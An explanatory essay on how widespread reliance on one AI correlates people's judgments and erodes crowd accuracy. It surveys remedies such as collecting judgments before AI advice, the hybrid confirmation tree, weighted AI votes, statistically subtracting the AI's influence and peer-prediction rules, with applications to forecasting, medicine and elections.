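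In one of their examples, the true number was −23 and the four signals were 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. Participants in the correlated version saw 810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5. They could have recovered the original signals by doubling each of the last three numbers and subtracting 810. Simply averaging the four numbers they saw gives about 442, because 810 then counts five times as much as each of the other original signals. Their median answer was 208.5, compared with 75 among people who saw the original signals.

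Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0 (fully corrected for the repetition) to 1 (ignored it). In the main experiment, the median was 0.68 with correlated messages and 0.05 with independent ones. Tripling the stakes left the median for correlated messages almost unchanged, at 0.65, and participants did not improve over ten rounds. When the researchers sorted participants into two types, about one in six corrected almost perfectly, and the rest mostly ignored the repetition.

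Simplifying the task brought the median down to zero. Many people can therefore make the correction when they notice they need to. This is harder in everyday life than in the laboratory, because a person who hears estimates from three friends usually doesn't know which of them asked a chatbot, or how far each moved towards its answer.

Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalued weakly correlated ones. People therefore seem more likely to overvalue than undervalue reports that all derive from one AI. This would make them too confident in an answer that many others repeat, and so more willing to adopt it.

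### Collecting judgments before the AI speaks

An organizer can avoid most of these difficulties by asking people for their answers before they see the AI's. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure of this kind, the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

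The researchers compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises one person, who then decides. Their ten datasets contained 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. The researchers reanalyzed existing judgments, forming every possible pair of people on each case. The results therefore show how accurate the tree would have been, but not how people would behave if they knew they were part of it.

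The advantage came from the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | AI right, person wrong | AI wrong, person right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Advised person ends up right | 34% | 80% |
| Second person, judging alone, is right | 71% | 47% |

People who receive advice mostly keep their own answer, whether or not the AI is right. A second person has no earlier answer to defend and usually reaches the AI's answer when it is correct. By these rough averages, the tree gains about 8 points on cases in the first column and loses about 4 on those in the second.

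The tree is therefore weak when the AI is wrong. In those cases it was right almost 12 percentage points less often than people with advice, and it came out ahead overall only because the AI was right in more than three quarters of cases. The tree also depends on the second person's competence. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, unaided people were right 51 percent of the time, so they broke ties little better than a coin toss would. By Berger and colleagues' formula, a tree combining such people with the dataset's AI, which was right 87 percent of the time, would be right only about 70 percent of the time. When the AI explained its advice, the tree did better than the advised person in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two, and worse in three, all of which used the fake reviews.

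The hybrid confirmation tree needs a second person only when the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in 22 percent of cases for book reviews and 49 percent for hotel reviews. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that the tree needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments than a majority vote of three people and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate. They also show that the benefit shrinks as human and AI decisions become more correlated. A doctor who has already asked a chatbot about a scan could increase that correlation if the chatbot tends to make the same mistakes as the hospital's AI.

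### One vote for the AI

The tree keeps people's judgments independent of the AI, but when many pairs use the same AI, their final decisions are correlated. In the worked example, people are right 60 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent. When the AI is right, the tree fails only if both people are wrong, so it is right 84 percent of the time. When the AI is wrong, both people must be right, which happens 36 percent of the time. If a thousand hospitals applied the tree to the same question with the same AI, most would be wrong whenever the AI was. Their errors would be more correlated than when three in ten people followed the AI, because the tree's accuracy falls from 84 to 36 percent when the AI is wrong, while the crowd's accuracy fell from 72 to 42 percent.

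This happens because the AI's verdict is counted in every hospital's vote. If the hospitals pooled their staff's separate judgments, they could count the AI once, weighted by its likelihood ratio. That ratio is 9 for the AI and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for one person. A lead of five human votes has a ratio of about 7.6, and a lead of six has about 11.4. The hospitals should therefore follow the AI unless the people who disagree with it outnumber those who agree by at least six.

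| | 1 person | 11 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges alone | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.979 | almost 1 |
| Three in ten follow the AI | 0.690 | 0.877 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| Everyone judges alone, then the AI gets one weighted vote | 0.900 | 0.907 | about 0.99 | almost 1 |

Giving the AI one weighted vote helps groups of every size. A small group can make full use of the AI's knowledge, while in a crowd of a thousand the majority's lead is almost always too large for the AI to overturn. To set the weight, the organizer needs to know roughly how accurate the people and the AI are. The result also assumes that people's errors are independent, which they are not on most public questions.

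### Giving people different advice

Withholding the AI's advice until people have decided will not help those who want it beforehand. One alternative is to personalize the advice, as Fügener and colleagues suggested. If an AI can predict which questions a person is likely to get wrong, it could advise them only on those, so that fewer people adopt any one of its mistakes.

In a crude version of this approach, the AI in the worked example gives its verdict on each question to a random half of the people who would have followed it. The share who defer falls from 30 to 15 percent, which is below the threshold of one sixth, so the majority of a very large crowd is almost always right again. The average person is right 64.5 percent of the time, halfway between 60 percent without AI and 69 percent with it. Personalization that directs each verdict to the people most likely to need it would keep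 more of the gain in individual accuracy.

Changing only the wording for each user would help much less, since everyone would still get the same verdict. A chatbot could also show different people different evidence, so that a misleading item reaches only some of them. But each person would then see less evidence, and someone asking about a medicine could reasonably object to getting half the available evidence so that the public is more accurate as a whole.

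### Subtracting the AI's influence

When people have already consulted the AI, it may still be possible to work out what they would have thought without it. Unlike the rumours and conversations that also shape opinion, an AI's answer can often be looked up or obtained again. If everyone moves a fraction w of the way towards an AI estimate g, and their mean afterwards is m, their mean beforehand was:

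unaided mean = (m − w × g) / (1 − w)

In the earlier example, everyone moved halfway towards an AI estimate of 80 and ended with a mean of 92. The formula gives (92 − 40)/0.5 = 104, the crowd's original mean. Enke and Zimmermann's participants had to make the same correction when they received averages that already included a signal they had seen.

The hard part is knowing w. If the organizer wrongly believed that people had moved 40 percent of the way to the AI's answer, the formula would give 100, and if the organizer believed 60 percent, it would give 110. The formula also multiplies any chance error in the observed mean by 1/(1 − w), which is 2 when w is 0.5 and 10 when w is 0.9. If everyone adopts the AI's answer, w is 1 and their independent judgments can't be recovered from their estimates.

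An organizer can measure w by showing slightly different AI estimates to randomly chosen groups. If one group sees an estimate 10 higher than another group does and its final mean is 5 higher, w is 0.5. It is simpler to keep one random group away from the AI, because that group's mean directly estimates the unaided mean. Without such an experiment, the organizer has to know who consulted which AI, what it told them and how far they moved. People must also have moved by amounts unrelated to their own estimates and must not have influenced one another in the meantime. Records are also important, because a company may have replaced the model by the time anyone repeats the question. Spiro's study of ChatGPT's influence had the same problem.

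A majority vote allows a similar correction. When the AI is wrong in the worked example, 58 percent of the public gives its answer. If 30 percent deferred, the other 28 percent came from the 70 percent who judged alone. So only 40 percent of the independent judges agreed with the AI, and the other 60 percent were right. The organizer needs only a rough estimate of the deference rate, since any figure between 16 and 44 percent leads to the correct answer in this example, whether the AI is right or wrong.

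This correction works because the crowd's answers are informative even when the majority is wrong. The AI's verdict gets 72 percent support when it is right and 58 percent when it is wrong. A simple majority count accepts the verdict in both cases, but anyone who knows how many people usually defer can tell the cases apart.

Removing the AI's influence also removes its help. When public evidence misleads people and the AI is right, subtracting that influence would turn a 58 percent majority for the correct answer back into a majority for the wrong one. In the numerical example, an AI estimate of 90 improves the crowd's mean from 104 to 97, and subtracting the AI's influence would return the mean to 104. It is better to recover the unaided estimate and then combine it with the AI's, weighting each by its past accuracy.

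### Asking people what others will answer

The organizer may not know which AI people used or what it told them. Two methods try to get around this by also asking each person what they expect other people to answer.

Palley and Soll published a method in 2019 for numerical estimates by people who share some of their information. Each person gives an estimate and also predicts the average of everyone else's estimates. Because people know that others have the shared information too, their predictions lean towards it more than their own estimates do. The difference between the average estimate and the average prediction therefore shows which way the shared information has shifted the average estimate. In its simplest form, the method moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by that difference.

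Suppose that people in the numerical example know that everyone has seen the AI's figure of 80 and moved halfway towards it. They don't know what others thought beforehand, so each uses their own revised estimate as a best guess. Their predictions of the crowd's answer then lie halfway between 80 and their own estimates, and average 86. The crowd's actual mean is 92, so the method adds the difference of 6 and gives 98, which is halfway back to the unaided mean of 104. A full correction would need twice the adjustment, and the organizer would have to know w to calculate it. The simple version corrects more cautiously, but the organizer can use it without knowing w or what the AI said.

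For questions with a few possible answers, Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict, often called the *surprisingly popular* answer. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, give the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg can guess that many others will get it wrong. Since both groups expect a large vote for "yes", "no" can turn out more popular than the average prediction, even if it loses the vote.

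McCoy and Prelec's formal example has two equally likely states of the world, A and B. Each person receives a clue, which favours A for 80 percent of people if A is true and for 70 percent if B is true. Everyone whose clue favours A votes for A, so A wins a large majority either way. Sensible people who know these percentages will predict, on average, that A will get about 75 percent of the vote. The true answer is therefore surprisingly popular in both cases, meaning that it gets more votes than people predicted.

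An AI that everyone has heard from creates the same pattern. In the worked example, its verdict gets 72 percent of the vote when right and 58 percent when wrong. People who know how accurate the AI is and how readily others believe it should predict a figure in between, typically about 70 percent. When the verdict is wrong, its support falls short of that prediction, so the rule picks the other answer. In principle, the rule can restore almost all the accuracy that a very large crowd lost, without anyone having to subtract the AI's influence.

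Both methods fail if people forget about the AI when they predict what others will say. Suppose everyone assumes that others judged independently and are right 60 percent of the time. Whichever answer a person holds, they will predict that about 52 percent of people share it. When 58 percent have the AI's wrong answer, the average prediction for that answer is only about 50 percent. The surprisingly popular rule selects the wrong answer because it is more common than predicted. Correlation neglect is a reason to expect such mistakes, although Enke and Zimmermann's results suggest that reminding people of the shared source could help.

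The surprisingly popular rule also works only if someone has evidence that points the right way. Its proof assumes a very large number of people who reason correctly about the same set of possible clues. McCoy and Prelec therefore built a statistical model that allows for noise in people's answers, and report that it performed well on data from seven studies, on questions ranging from the prices of artworks to the diagnosis of skin lesions. How well people can predict a chatbot's influence would need a separate test.

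### Forecasting panels, medicine and elections

A forecasting panel can use almost all of these procedures. Its organizer can collect sealed forecasts before anyone consults an AI, randomly decide who sees the AI's forecast, and ask members to predict the panel's average. The organizer can also pay members for accuracy, and McCoy and Prelec note that the answers and predictions they collect are enough to make honest voting worthwhile. Because a panel answers many questions whose outcomes become known, the organizer can learn how much weight to give the AI's forecasts. The main difficulty is enforcement, since members working from home can ask a chatbot before submitting their first forecast.

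Medicine suits procedures that need only two or three people. Two doctors can read a scan independently of the AI and each other, and a hospital can save its most experienced doctors for cases of disagreement. In the five datasets where Berger and colleagues could compare people's skill, pairing a weak first judge with a strong second one was 17 points more accurate than giving the weak judge AI advice. Pairing two weak judges was about 1 point less accurate than AI advice. Methods based on predicting other people's answers need more judges than a patient normally has, but could be useful when many doctors label images to train or test an AI.

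Almost none of these methods can be used in an election. People consult chatbots for weeks before they vote, so officials cannot collect their judgments before the AI influences them, and a secret ballot prevents anyone from linking a vote to what an AI told the voter. Even with a perfect estimate of the AI's influence, it would be improper to change the result. Subtracting that influence would cancel votes because of how people had formed their opinions, and the surprisingly popular rule would sometimes declare the side with fewer votes the winner. Supporters of a party could also manipulate that rule by predicting a low vote for their own side. And many voters are expressing a preference, which has no correct answer to recover.

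Researchers can still apply these methods to the factual questions in a campaign. They could ask a random sample of citizens about a tax's likely effect on revenue, with some people using an AI and others not, and publish both results before the vote. Voters could then see how far the AI had moved opinion, but the published results would become another source that many of them share.
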